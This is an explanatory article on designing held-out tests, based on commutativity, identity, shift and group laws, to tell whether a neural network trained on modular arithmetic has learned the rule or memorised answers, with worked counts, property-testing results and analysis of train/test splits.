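# Using held-out symmetry and commutativity tests to tell whether a network has learned an algebraic rule

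## Rule or stored answers: why test accuracy can leave the question open

A held-out symmetry test checks whether a neural network has learned an arithmetic operation or has stored the answers from its training. A neural network is a computer program with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters little by little until the program's answers to many example questions match the correct ones. A network trained on sums can get all of them right either by using a general method of adding or by storing each answer, so its accuracy on those sums doesn't show which it has done. The test therefore uses sums that did not occur in training but whose answers follow from a law of arithmetic. If 3+8 was among the training sums, the experimenter asks for 8+3. The experimenter may also ask for sums with zero, where a network that can add should return the other number.

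### The operation table and its laws

Such tests are easiest to follow on an operation small enough to write out in full, such as addition modulo 5. This is ordinary addition except that it wraps round at 5, so 3+4 gives 7−5, or 2. An operation table gives the answer for every ordered pair of inputs, with the first input as the row and the second as the column. The inputs and answers are whole numbers from 0 to 4, so the table has 25 cells.

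| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Commutativity is the law that swapping the two inputs leaves the answer unchanged, so a+b = b+a. It makes the table symmetrical about the diagonal from top left to bottom right. For example, (3,1) is the mirror pair of (1,3); their cells lie opposite each other across that diagonal, and both contain 4. Inputs on the diagonal, such as (2,2), have no mirror pair. Many operations are not commutative. Subtraction modulo 5, for instance, gives 2 for 3−1 but 3 for 1−3.

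An identity element leaves every other element unchanged. In addition modulo 5 it is 0, so the row and column labelled 0 repeat the headings. An absorbing element gives the same answer whatever the other input is. Addition modulo 5 has none, because every row contains all five answers. In multiplication modulo 5, 0 is absorbing, so its row and column contain only zeros. Commutativity constrains far more cells than an identity or absorbing element does.

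### Training pairs and held-out pairs

To see what a network does with unfamiliar pairs, experimenters train it on some of the cells, called the training pairs, and test it on the rest, called the held-out pairs. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compared the task to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku. Their networks received each number as a symbol, without its digits or any indication that 3 comes after 2, so anything a network learned about 3 had to come from the cells in which 3 appears. For such a network, adding modulo 4 and multiplying the non-zero numbers modulo 5 are the same task with the symbols renamed.

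A finite table also avoids a complication in most tests of machine learning, where a network may fail because the test questions are of a new kind. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that randomly held-out pairs are missing entries of the same table. A network that fails on them has therefore fitted its training pairs without capturing the rule that generated them.

### Four explanations of a correct answer

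Zhao gives a small example modulo 5. If a network is trained on 1+2=3, 1+4=0 and 3+4=2 and gets all three right, at least four explanations are consistent with its answers.

The network may be doing plain lookup, with each answer stored under its ordered pair and nothing carried over to any other pair. It then has no stored answer for a held-out pair, so its output there amounts to a guess, which is right about one time in five on this table. Power and colleagues found something close to this when they trained networks on the operation x³+xy²+y modulo 97. Even with 95% of the table to learn from, the networks failed to generalise within the allotted training, and the researchers concluded that the networks had effectively just memorised the training data.

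Alternatively, the network may have stored each answer under the unordered pair, so that 1+2 and 2+1 both retrieve the same stored 3. It would then answer every training pair correctly when the order is reversed, without doing any addition. If neither 2+4 nor 4+2 occurred in training, it would have to guess, but it would give the same guess for both.

Some networks can learn this shortcut easily. Power and colleagues used transformers, the design behind most language models, in which a separate signal marks each symbol's place in the sequence. If a transformer ignores that signal, 1+2 and 2+1 are the same input to it. They suspected that this partly explains why their networks needed less data for commutative operations such as x+y than for closely related ones such as x−y. If an operation is not commutative and the training data include both orders of a pair, the shortcut cannot fit the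 data, because 3−1 and 1−3, for example, need different answers.

A third possibility is that the network has learned a collection of partial heuristics. In the example, it might have learned that a 4 in second place lowers the first number by one, which covers 1+4 and 3+4, and stored the answer to 1+2 separately. It would then get 2+4 right but might well get 4+2 wrong.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a mechanism of this sort in four language models published between 2021 and 2024. They used short problems such as "226 – 68 =", which the models answered in a single step, and traced the answers to a small set of neurons, the network's basic units. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour. One neuron became active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the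 numbers in that range. Others responded to an even first number, or to a number within some interval. Each added only a little to the score of the right answer, but together they gave 158 the highest score. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, so these heuristics contributed substantially to the answers, but no single one determined them.

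It is harder to predict how a network that relies on a collection of heuristics will do on an untrained pair. It should succeed where the heuristics that apply together give enough support to the right answer, and fail elsewhere. Nikankin and colleagues found that, on average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. They caution that they defined the types of heuristic by hand, and that their models read each number as a single unit, so models that read digit by digit might work differently.

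The last explanation is the rule, a single procedure that applies to every pair, such as starting at a and moving b places round a circle of five. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses length of description to separate a rule from a list. A list gets longer as the number of pairs grows, but a rule does not. For addition modulo 113, a full list has 12,769 entries, and a list that stores a + b and b + a as one entry still has 6,441. The rule takes one line, as it does modulo 5.

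For four pairs outside Zhao's training set, the explanations predict the following.

| Explanation | 2+1 | 2+4 | 4+2 | 2+2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lookup | guess | guess | guess | guess |
| Order-blind lookup | 3 | guess | same guess as for 2+4 | guess |
| Heuristic for a 4 in second place, with 1+2 stored | guess | 1 | guess | guess |
| Rule | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

### Why one accuracy figure fits several explanations

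The usual measure of success is the share of held-out pairs the network gets right. This figure combines results from very different cells. If an experimenter trains a network on 15 cells of the 5×5 table, and seven of the 10 held-out cells are mirror pairs of training pairs, order-blind lookup scores at least 70%. A set of heuristics that happens to cover seven of the 10 cells also scores 70%, as does a network that applies the rule but gets three pairs wrong.

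Larger tables have the same problem. Freeborn trained a network on a random 60% of the pairs for addition modulo 113 and argued that a memorising solution has no particular reason to succeed on the pairs it never saw. That is true of plain lookup, but a lookup that ignores order would score roughly 60% without any adding, because about 60% of the held-out pairs appear in training in reverse order. Freeborn's network eventually came close to 100%, which rules out both kinds of lookup, since about 40% of the held-out pairs were not in training in either order. A score of 60% would have ruled out only plain lookup. If the experimenter had held out only reversed copies of training pairs, even a perfect score would have been consistent with lookup that ignores order.

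A perfect test score does not show that the network used a single procedure. Power and colleagues built a table that uses division modulo 97 when the second number is odd and subtraction when it is even. Their networks could generalise on it, so a network can evidently fill in missing cells even when different cells need different operations. A collection of heuristics that gives the right answer for every cell of a finite table is as accurate as the rule.

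### The problem as "Learning to Execute" put it in 2014

This problem predates the work on small tables. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one character at a time, to predict the output of short computer programs and to add long numbers. It reached 99% accuracy on sums of two nine-digit numbers, with the training and test problems kept strictly separate. There are about 10¹⁸ possible pairs, so the network could not have relied on storing whole sums. Yet in a section headed "Critique", they wrote, "We do not know how heavily our model relies on memorization".

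Zaremba and Sutskever worried that a network might rely on partial methods. It could add column by column and ignore carrying, which gives the right answer whenever no carry occurs. It could also memorise all sums of two-digit numbers and break longer sums into such pieces. Neither simple scheme would reach 99% on nine-digit numbers, since about half of all columns receive a carry, but a modest refinement would. The refined scheme works out the carry into each column from only the two columns to its right. It goes wrong only when both of those columns add up to exactly 9 and a carry arrives from further right. With random digits, a column adds up to 9 one time in ten, so the scheme gets about one digit in 200 wrong (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5) and scores 99.5% per digit, although it has no general method for carrying. Zaremba and Sutskever counted accuracy per character and supplied the correct earlier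 digits of the answer while the network produced the next one, so their figure is higher than the share of sums the network would get entirely right.

They suggested that test data very different from the training data could settle the question, and noted that in their own experiments the two had the same distribution. Another approach is to keep the numbers familiar and change the question in a way that should not affect the answer. Freeborn argues that a system must be stable under such changes before we can say it has done more than memorise. These changes include the symmetries of an algebraic relation, such as swapping the inputs of a sum. Stability is not sufficient, however, because a lookup table that ignores the order of the inputs also gives the same answer after every swap.

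### Grokking

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported a sharp rise in held-out accuracy long after training accuracy had reached 100%. They named it grokking, and it made small tables a popular place to study these questions. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. The network got nearly all its training pairs right in under 1,000 training steps, showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000, and approached full accuracy on the held-out pairs only near 1,000,000. They found such delays typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise at all; with more data, the two accuracies rose more nearly together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) later induced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on tasks like the original ones. In *Grokking Beyond Neural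 Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) observed it in other kinds of statistical model, including linear regression. Grokking is useful for evaluating tests because the same network, with the same table and training pairs, goes from fitting those pairs without generalising to answering the held-out pairs correctly. Its training accuracy is the same at both stages, so an experimenter can check whether a proposed test detects the change.

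In a test based on algebraic laws, the experimenter first chooses held-out pairs whose answers follow from a law and the training examples. The experimenter then works out what answers plain lookup, order-blind lookup, partial heuristics and the rule would each give for those pairs, and compares them with the network's answers.

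## What each algebraic law says about untrained pairs

An algebraic law is a set of equations between cells of the operation table. If training supplied one cell in an equation, the law predicts another. Some laws predict much more than others, and we can measure the difference by counting the tables that satisfy each law. A table for five elements has 25 cells with five possible answers each, so there are 5²⁵ tables, or about 3×10¹⁷. Only one of them is addition modulo 5. Zhao's three training facts, 1+2=3, 1+4=0 and 3+4=2, fix three cells and leave 5²² possible tables, about 2.4×10¹⁵.

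Below, f(a,b) stands for the answer a network gives to the inputs a and b, whether or not it is the right one.

### Commutativity

Combined with Zhao's three facts, commutativity determines three more cells: 2+1=3, 4+1=0 and 4+3=2. Each remaining off-diagonal cell must equal its mirror image, but commutativity doesn't determine their shared value.

A 5×5 table has ten mirror pairs, so commutativity amounts to ten equations. The five diagonal cells and one cell from each mirror pair can be chosen freely, which gives 5¹⁵ (about 30 billion) commutative tables. These include the table for multiplication and a table with a 2 in every cell. Any violation of commutativity shows that a network has not learned addition perfectly, but a network that obeys it everywhere could have learned any of these tables.

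### The zero laws and their shortcuts

If 0 is the identity element, then f(a,0) = a and f(0,a) = a. This fixes the nine cells in the row and column labelled 0 and leaves the other 16 free, so 5¹⁶ tables satisfy it. Adding commutativity brings the number down to 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625. Here is one of them, in which the answer is simply the larger of the two inputs:

| larger of | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
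| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **2** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **3** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **4** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The table is symmetric and 0 leaves every number unchanged, but all 16 cells that don't involve 0 are wrong for addition modulo 5. Both laws also hold if we change only 2+4 and 4+2 from 1 to 3 in the true addition table, which leaves the other 23 cells correct.

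A network can pass the identity test by copying the other input whenever one input is 0. It needs to recognise only one symbol to do this, and it can memorise the answers to all other sums. If it trained on 0+1, 0+2 and 0+3 and then answers 0+4 correctly, lookup is an unlikely explanation, but copying is still a good one.

Multiplication has an even simpler shortcut. Its zero law, f(a,0) = f(0,a) = 0, also determines nine of the 25 products modulo 5, and a network can satisfy it by answering 0 whenever an input is 0. A network that always answers 0 also satisfies the law and passes any commutativity test, but gets only those nine products right.

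### Associativity and inverses

Associativity allows regrouping: (a+b)+c = a+(b+c). To test it, an experimenter has to feed the network's answers back in as inputs and check whether f(f(a,b),c) equals f(a,f(b,c)). Each check uses four answers, so a failure shows that at least one is wrong but not which one.

Given the right five sums modulo 5, associativity determines the other 20. Suppose a network has learned only to add 1, so it has 0+1=1, 1+1=2, 2+1=3, 3+1=4 and 4+1=0. Because 2 is 1+1, adding 2 must be the same as adding 1 twice, so 4+2 = (4+1)+1 = 0+1 = 1, and the rest of the column for 2 follows in the same way. The column for 3 then follows from 3 = 2+1, the column for 4 from 4 = 3+1, and the column for 0 from 0 = 4+1.

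Without such facts, associativity allows many operations that have little to do with addition. Taking the larger number is associative, and so is always returning the first input. There are 183,732 associative 5×5 tables.

Requiring inverses excludes both of those examples. The inverse of an element is the one that combines with it to give the identity. For addition modulo 5, the inverse of 3 is 2, because 3+2=0. If the operation is "take the larger", nothing combines with 3 to give 0. A set with an associative operation, an identity element and an inverse for every element is a group. *Group Isomorphism and the Polylogarithmic-Time Hierarchy* (2026) uses an equivalent definition that is easier to check on a table, in which every row and column contains each element exactly once and associativity holds for all triples.

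Only six tables on the numbers 0 to 4 are groups with 0 as the identity. In any group of five elements, repeatedly adding a non-identity element to itself reaches all the others before it returns to the identity. Starting from 1, the results of 1+1, 1+1+1 and 1+1+1+1 must therefore be 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are six possible orders, and each determines the whole table. The fact 1+1=2 leaves two of them, and 2+1=3 then leaves one, which is addition modulo 5. Zhao's facts also leave only addition modulo 5, because 1+4=0 puts 4 last and 1+2=3 puts 3 immediately after 2. All six tables are commutative, so requiring commutativity as well would not rule out any of them.

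In a group, a single fact is also enough to identify 0 as the identity element. Suppose that 0+3=3, and call the identity e. Adding the inverse of 3 on the right of both sides gives 0+e = e. But 0+e is 0, because e leaves everything unchanged, so 0 = e. One trained fact about zero therefore predicts the other eight cells in its row and column. This argument only works if the table is a group, since in an arbitrary table 0+3=3 has no bearing on 0+2, and the experimenter doesn't know whether the network has learned a group.

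Multiplication modulo 5 is a group only if 0 is left out. Four tables on the numbers 1 to 4 are groups with 1 as the identity, and only the correct one has 2×2=4. The group laws don't determine the nine cells in the row and column for 0, because 0 has no inverse under multiplication. Filling those cells requires the absorbing law or a law connecting multiplication with addition. For example, the distributive law a×(b+c) = a×b + a×c gives a×0 = a×(0+0) = a×0 + a×0, and subtracting a×0 from both sides gives a×0 = 0.

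### The shift law

Moving one unit from the second input to the first leaves a sum unchanged, so f(a+1, b−1) = f(a,b), with both inputs wrapping round at 5. This means 0+4, 1+3, 2+2, 3+1 and 4+0 must all have the same answer. The law divides the table into five sets of five cells, one for each value of a+b mod 5. Each set can take any of the five answers, so 5⁵ = 3,125 tables satisfy the law.

Each training fact now predicts four others. Zhao's three facts determine 15 cells and leave open only the sets whose sums are 1 and 4, so 25 tables are possible. All of them are commutative, because (a,b) and (b,a) always belong to the same set.

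The shift law and the identity law together force addition. Applying the shift b times moves the whole of the second input into the first:

f(a,b) = f(a+1, b−1) = f(a+2, b−2) = … = f(a+b, 0) = a+b

The last step uses only the half of the identity law that has 0 in second place, f(a,0) = a. For 3+4 modulo 5, the steps are f(3,4) = f(4,3) = f(0,2) = f(1,1) = f(2,0) = 2. Both laws are needed, because each also holds for tables that aren't addition. The shift law holds for a table with 2 in every cell, and the identity law holds for a table that gives the larger of the two inputs.

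The shift law follows from associativity if the network already adds 1 correctly in either order. When the middle element of the triple is 1, associativity requires f(f(a,1),c) = f(a,f(1,c)), which for such a network reduces to the shift law, f(a+1,c) = f(a,c+1). The shift law is easier to test because it compares two direct answers, without feeding any output back into the network.

### Ranking the laws

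| Laws satisfied | Tables left | Tables left that also fit Zhao's three facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 3×10¹⁷ | about 2.4×10¹⁵ |
| 0 is the identity | about 1.5×10¹¹ | 1,220,703,125 |
| Commutativity | about 3×10¹⁰ | 244,140,625 |
| Commutativity, and 0 is the identity | 9,765,625 | 78,125 |
| Shift law | 3,125 | 25 |
| Group with identity 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Shift law, and 0 is the identity | 1 | 1 |

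On a table this small, commutativity excludes only slightly more than the identity law, because it supplies ten equations and the identity law supplies nine. The gap grows quickly with the size of the table. Modulo 113, commutativity supplies 6,328 equations and the identity law only 225.

The counts treat all tables as equally likely, but training tends to produce some kinds of table and not others. It therefore matters more which plausible explanations a pass would exclude. The zero laws are the weakest by this measure, since a network can satisfy them by copying or by always answering 0. A pass on commutativity counts against plain lookup, but not against lookup that ignores order. A pass on the shift law counts against both, because 1+3 and 2+2 are separate entries even in a list that ignores order, and nothing in the list makes their answers match. A network that passes the shift law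 on untrained pairs has, in effect, grouped them by sum. It may still give the wrong answer for a sum, which the identity law or a few training facts would reveal.

### What passing on a random sample proves

Modulo 113, an experimenter can collect every answer and check each law exactly. For larger tables, the experimenter needs to sample, so the result is only approximate. If swapping the inputs changes the answer in 2% of all cells, then changing half of those cells, one from each mirror pair, would make the table commutative. A sample with few disagreements is therefore evidence that the table differs from some commutative table in only a small fraction of cells, though that commutative table need not be addition.

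Computer scientists who study property testing have worked out what random checks prove for several stronger laws. Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing*, credits Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld with pioneering the field. Their problem resembled that of testing a network. As Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, they had a program meant to compute a certain function and wanted to check whether it did and, if it was nearly right, to correct it.

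Their linearity test checks whether a function h is a homomorphism, meaning that h(x)+h(y) = h(x+y) for all x and y. The tester picks x and y at random, asks for the values of h at x, y and x+y, and checks the equation. The test applies to an operation table if each pair of inputs is treated as a single x. Pairs are added place by place, so the check becomes f(a,b) + f(c,d) = f(a+c, b+d). The experimenter does all the additions, and the network supplies the three values of f. Modulo a prime p, the functions that always pass have the form ma+nb for fixed m and n. These include addition, subtraction, copying the first input and always answering 0.

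A homomorphism always passes the test. Goldreich proves that a function which differs from every homomorphism on at least a fraction δ of its inputs fails with probability at least δ/2 or 1/6, whichever is smaller. The proof uses majority vote to construct a new function, whose value at each x is the most common value of f(x+y) − f(y) over all y. If f fails the test with probability less than 1/6, then for every x more than two thirds of the choices of y give the same value, and the new function is an exact homomorphism that matches f on most inputs.

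*Non-Abelian Homomorphism Testing, and Distributions Close to Their Self-Convolutions* (Ben Or, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2004) gives a sharper bound for all finite groups. If the failure rate r is below 2/9, the function differs from some homomorphism on at most a fraction (3 − √(9 − 24r))/12 of its inputs, which is less than r/2.

Suppose a network passes all 300 random checks modulo 997. The experimenter can then be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. By the theorem, its answers match some rule ma+nb on all but 0.34% of the table, or about 3,300 of 994,009 cells. Any rule of this form other than addition agrees with addition on only one cell in 997, so if the network also gets most ordinary sums right, the rule must be addition.

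The limit of 2/9 matters in practice because once the failure rate reaches it, even a high pass rate can mean very little. Ben Or and colleagues construct a function that divides its input by three and rounds to the nearest whole number, with inputs that wrap round at a power of three and outputs that wrap round at the next lower power. It passes seven checks out of nine, or 78%, yet no homomorphism agrees with it on more than three inputs, however large the table. A 78% pass rate on linearity checks therefore does not show that 78% of a network's answers, or even 10%, came from one rule.

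The theorem also requires x and y to be drawn at random from the whole table, including training pairs, so an experimenter who draws only from held-out pairs cannot rely on it. A bound on errors over the whole table may also be of little use for a small held-out set. If the experimenter in the example had held out only 2,000 cells, the network could have got all of them wrong and still been within the bound. With a more usual amount of held-out data, though, a network that only looked up memorized answers would soon fail a check. Each check uses three cells, so the failure rate is almost three times the error rate. By the inequalities that Ben Or and colleagues prove, a table that differs from the nearest homomorphism in 5% of its cells fails between 13.5% and 14.5% of checks, provided its failure rate is below 2/9.

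Ordinary whole numbers don't wrap around, so the sum of two inputs can fall outside the range under test. In *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers*, Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014) prove that a linearity test still works for whole numbers of a limited length, and that the number of queries it needs doesn't grow with the range.

Associativity is harder to check by sampling. *Operations that are not quite associative* (The Universe of Disco, 2018) quotes work from the 1990s in which Rajagopalan and Schulman point out that, for any table with three or more elements, some operation has exactly one non-associative triple. For example, with three elements u, v and w, let u∗v be v and every other product be w. Then (u∗u)∗v is w but u∗(u∗v) is v, while the other 26 triples are all associative. In a table of 997 elements, random sampling would hit a single non-associative triple about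 once in a billion attempts.

Rajagopalan and Schulman got around this by testing many triples at once. *An Amplification Trick and STOC 2010* (2010) explains that their method uses formal sums, which are in effect random subsets of the elements. To combine two subsets, the method combines every element of the first with every element of the second and cancels any result that occurs an even number of times. Modulo 5, combining {1,3} with {2,4} gives 3, 0, 0 and 2, and the two zeros cancel to leave {2,3}. The test takes three random subsets and compares the two ways of grouping them. If only one triple fails, the groupings differ exactly when each subset contains the corresponding element of that triple, which happens one time in eight. More generally, according to *Associativity and general identity testing*, a single run misses a non-associative operation with probability at most 7/8, so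 35 runs reduce the chance of a miss to below 1%. Each run takes time proportional to the number of cells, n², while checking every triple takes time proportional to n³.

This establishes associativity for the whole table, up to that small chance of error, but it requires the whole table as input. The method in *Linear-Time Verification of Rings and Fields* (2026) also requires the whole table, but it removes that chance of error for rings, which are structures with both an addition and a multiplication.

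Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999), in *Spot-Checkers*, accepted a weaker conclusion so that they could read far fewer cells. Their test picks two of the three elements at random and tries every possible value of the third. They claimed that if a table is already known to have no repeats in any row or column, the number of steps needed to show that its operation is close to an associative one is roughly proportional to n. Without that assumption, they needed roughly n^1.5 steps.

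Goldreich and Tauber (2024), in *On Testing Group Properties*, believe the proof has a gap because one step replaces the corrected operation with the original one without justification. They prove a similar result by another route. Their tester keeps the associativity check and also checks that randomly chosen rows and columns contain no repeats, and that no value occurs twice in a column within randomly chosen blocks of the table. It never rejects a true group. If a table differs from every group table on more than a fraction ε of its cells, the tester rejects it with probability at least 2/3, in roughly n/ε steps.

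Every group with a prime number of elements is modular addition with the symbols renamed, so a network that passes would have a table close to one of those renamings, and the training facts would be needed to determine which one. Groups of other sizes may not be commutative. Goldreich and Tauber cite a result that in any non-commutative group, at least 3/8 of the ordered pairs give different answers when swapped, so ten random pairs would all miss the failure less than 1% of the time. In a table that isn't a group, commutativity can fail for a single pair of elements, and ten random pairs would almost certainly miss it.

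## Choosing which pairs to hold out

How much a correct answer to the held-out sum 8+3 shows depends on which sums the network trained on. If it trained on 3+8, it could have looked up that answer and ignored the order of the numbers. If it trained on neither order, it must have got the answer from other sums. The choice of held-out pairs therefore determines which explanations a good score can rule out, and we can calculate in advance what each kind of lookup would score.

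### Random splits

The usual method is to pick the training cells at random. In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, Tan and Huang (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113, or about 3,831 of its 12,769 cells. Plain lookup can only guess on the other 8,938 cells, so it is right about 0.9% of the time (1 in 113). Order-blind lookup does much better, because the mirror of a held-out pair has a 30% chance of being in the training set.

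For a table with p elements and a training share t, the expected score of order-blind lookup is

q + (1 − q)/p, where q = t(1 − 1/p).

Here q is the share of held-out pairs whose mirror is in training, and the second term accounts for lucky guesses. The factor (1 − 1/p) is there because cells on the diagonal have no mirror. Modulo 113, the formula gives 30% when t is 0.3 and 79% when t is 0.8.

This baseline varies widely between published studies. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) used 70% of the same table for training, so order-blind lookup would score 70%. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used 20% of the table modulo 97, so order-blind lookup would score only 21%. A held-out accuracy of 65% would be below the baseline in the first study and far above it in the second. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) divides the table modulo 97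 in half and calls this a "disjoint-pair" split, intended to prevent memorisation of pairs. No ordered pair appears in both halves, but order-blind lookup would still get half of the test right.

Real networks can go through a stage that looks much like order-blind lookup. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained a small transformer on a random 33% of the table modulo 61 and scored the held-out pairs in two groups. About 800 of the 2,494 held-out pairs had their mirror in training. In eight of ten runs, the network got 90% of these right within 520 updates. On the pairs with neither order in training, typical accuracy reached 10% only after about 1,800 updates and 90% after about 5,400. Between 560 and 700 updates, overall held-out accuracy was roughly 27% to 34%, and the formula gives 34% for order-blind lookup.

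Scoring the two groups separately needs no extra training, so anyone with a random split can do it. But the group without mirrors may be small. Modulo 113, it contains about 6,200 off-diagonal cells when the network trains on 30% of the table, but only about 500 when it trains on 80%.

### Mirrored splits

In a mirrored split, one order of each pair goes into training and the other into the test. Modulo 113, this gives 6,328 training cells and 6,328 mirrored test cells. Plain lookup again scores 0.9%, but order-blind lookup scores 100%. The 113 diagonal cells need a separate score, since order-blind lookup does no better than chance on them.

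A pass shows that the network's answers carry over from one order to the other. This is harder than passing on the mirrored cells of a random split, because the training data here contain no pair in both orders and so no direct evidence that order doesn't matter. A random 80% split contains both orders of about 4,000 pairs, from which a network could learn to ignore order.

The experimenter should choose at random which order of each pair to train on. If the smaller number always came first, the training set would never have 112 in first place or 0 in second place, except perhaps in the pairs (112, 112) and (0, 0). Many networks have separate parameters for the two places, so they might fail the test only because it puts some numbers in places where they never appeared during training.

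### Paired splits

A paired split keeps both orders of a pair together, either in training or in the test. Order-blind lookup then has no stored answer for any test pair, so it scores 0.9%, the same as plain lookup. A network that does clearly better must be using some relation between different sums.

Researchers in other fields take similar precautions. *Simplifying Polylogarithms with Machine Learning* (2022) raises the concern that a test expression might be a training expression with its terms reordered. The physical system in *Non-Polynomial Wave Computation through Recurrent Resonant Scattering* (2026) has a mirror symmetry between input positions, so the researchers always put mirrored positions on the same side of the split.

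A paired split, which keeps both orders of a pair on the same side, gives the network fewer distinct pairs to train on than a random split of the same size. A random 30% of the table contains about 51% of all unordered pairs, because many of them get in through only one of their two orders, while a paired 30% contains only 30%. A network that already treats both orders alike therefore gets less information from the paired split, since the second order of a pair adds little that is new. In general, a random share t of the table contains about t(2−t) of the unordered pairs, so a paired split must use a share of about t(2−t) for training to include as many.

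Kumar and Sankaranarayanan made this comparison modulo 61. Their training sets, a random 33% of pairs and a paired 55%, each contained a little over 1,000 unordered pairs. Accuracy on pairs with neither order in training reached 10% at nearly the same time under both splits, after 1,800 and 1,900 updates. It then rose more slowly under the paired split, reaching 90% after 7,600 updates instead of 5,400. With a paired 33%, which contained only 622 unordered pairs, the network did not generalise within 15,000 updates, although they tried this only once. They concluded that the number of different unordered pairs appears to determine when held-out accuracy starts to rise. An experimenter who switches from a random to a paired split at the same percentage may therefore see accuracy drop because the network has fewer unordered pairs to learn from.

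The same problem affects an experiment in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024), which discarded one order of every pair modulo 53 before dividing the rest into training and test sets. Held-out accuracy peaked at 85%, but removing the mirrored pairs also halved the data. When a larger table left about as many pairs as the full original, accuracy rose substantially, but not to 100%. The experiment also kept only pairs in which one particular input was the larger, so some numbers rarely appeared in one of the two positions.

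### Withholding a whole element

An experimenter can also hold out every pair that contains a chosen element, such as 7. Modulo 113, this removes one row and one column, or 225 cells. Since the mirrors of these cells are also missing, both kinds of lookup score 0.9%.

If every pair containing 7 is held out, a network that has learned to add may well score no better on those pairs than one that hasn't. A person could fill in the missing cells by elimination, because each row of the table contains every answer once and the answer missing from the row for 3 must be 3+7. Training doesn't use elimination, and if each number is a separate symbol, a network trained without 7 gets no information that places 7 between 6 and 8. A low score therefore tells us very little about whether the network has learned addition, though a high one would be remarkable.

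| Split of the table modulo 113 | Plain lookup | Order-blind lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 30% for training | 0.9% | 30% |
| Random, 80% for training | 0.9% | 79% |
| Mirrored, off the diagonal | 0.9% | 100% |
| Paired | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| One element withheld | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The mirrored split tests whether the network has learned the swap, and the paired split tests whether it has learned anything beyond the swap. A study is more informative if it reports both. Near-perfect accuracy on the mirrored split with chance accuracy on the paired split would suggest that the network looks up memorized answers while ignoring the order of the inputs. High accuracy on the paired split alone would not show how the network handles a pair it was trained on in only one order.

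### A worked case: sums as pictures

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used all four kinds of split on one task in *Arithmetic addition of two integers by deep image classification networks*, before anyone had reported grokking. They trained image classifiers to sort pictures of sums such as "6+19" by answer. The networks weren't told what a digit or a plus sign means, and the answers were just class labels, so nothing indicated that 25 comes after 24. The smallest table had 100 sums, using numbers from 0 to 9, and the largest had 90,000, using numbers up to 299. The team trained each network ten times and reported the results for one design, SENet, because two others gave very similar results.

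The idea came from research on how children learn to add. Some children can answer 4+1 after learning 1+2, 2+1, 1+3, 3+1, 2+3, 3+2 and 1+4. Liu and colleagues remarked that these children may not understand commutativity at all.

For their mirrored split, Liu and colleagues withheld every sum of the form n+n and trained on one randomly chosen order of every other pair. Accuracy on the reversed sums increased with the size of the table and was almost 100% on the largest. In one run on the table of 10,000 sums, about 30 errors clustered around 0+0. Over ten runs, most errors involved very small or very large answers, which they attributed to a shortage of training examples. Such answers do have few examples under this split, with only one training picture for the answer 2 compared with 50 for the answer 99.

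Liu and colleagues took the result on mirrored pairs as evidence that the networks had learned commutativity. It does show that, on large tables, answers carried over from one order to the other. They also concluded that the networks had learned the law of addition, but the mirrored result alone cannot support that, because a lookup table that ignores order would have scored 100% on the same sums. The result also doesn't show that the networks learned commutativity as a separate fact, since a network that adds correctly gives the same answer in both orders.

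The diagonal sums from the same experiment are better evidence for addition, because neither kind of lookup has a stored answer for them. On tables of 900 or more sums, the networks answered every n+n correctly except 0+0 and N+N, where N is the largest number in the table. Those two failures are not evidence against addition, because no other sum has the answer 0 or 2N, so neither label appeared in training.

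The paired split extends this evidence to far more sums. On the table of 100, the networks failed even when Liu and colleagues withheld a single pair in both orders. On the table of 900, the networks needed 86% of the sums for training to get over 90% of the rest right, but on the table of 90,000 they needed only 20%. Neither kind of lookup could come close to 90% accuracy on the remaining 72,000 or so sums, so these networks had learned relations between different sums. Although the percentage needed for training fell, the number of training pictures rose from about 770 to 18,000, or from about 13 to 30 per possible answer.

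With a completely random split of the largest table, training on 15% of the entries was enough for over 90% accuracy. This is a smaller share than the paired split's 20%, but it contains more different unordered pairs, about 12,500 compared with about 9,000.

Liu and colleagues then withheld every sum containing certain numbers. When they withheld a single number, the networks solved all the sums that contained it. When they withheld 33 to 37 and 62 to 68, which removed 2,256 of the table's 10,000 sums from training, the networks still got most of the removed sums right. The errors were concentrated in sums where both numbers came from the withheld ranges, and most of the wrong answers were exactly 10 too low. For 66+65, one network gave 121 a probability of 55% and the correct answer, 131, 44%, apparently because it failed to carry the 1 from the ones column.

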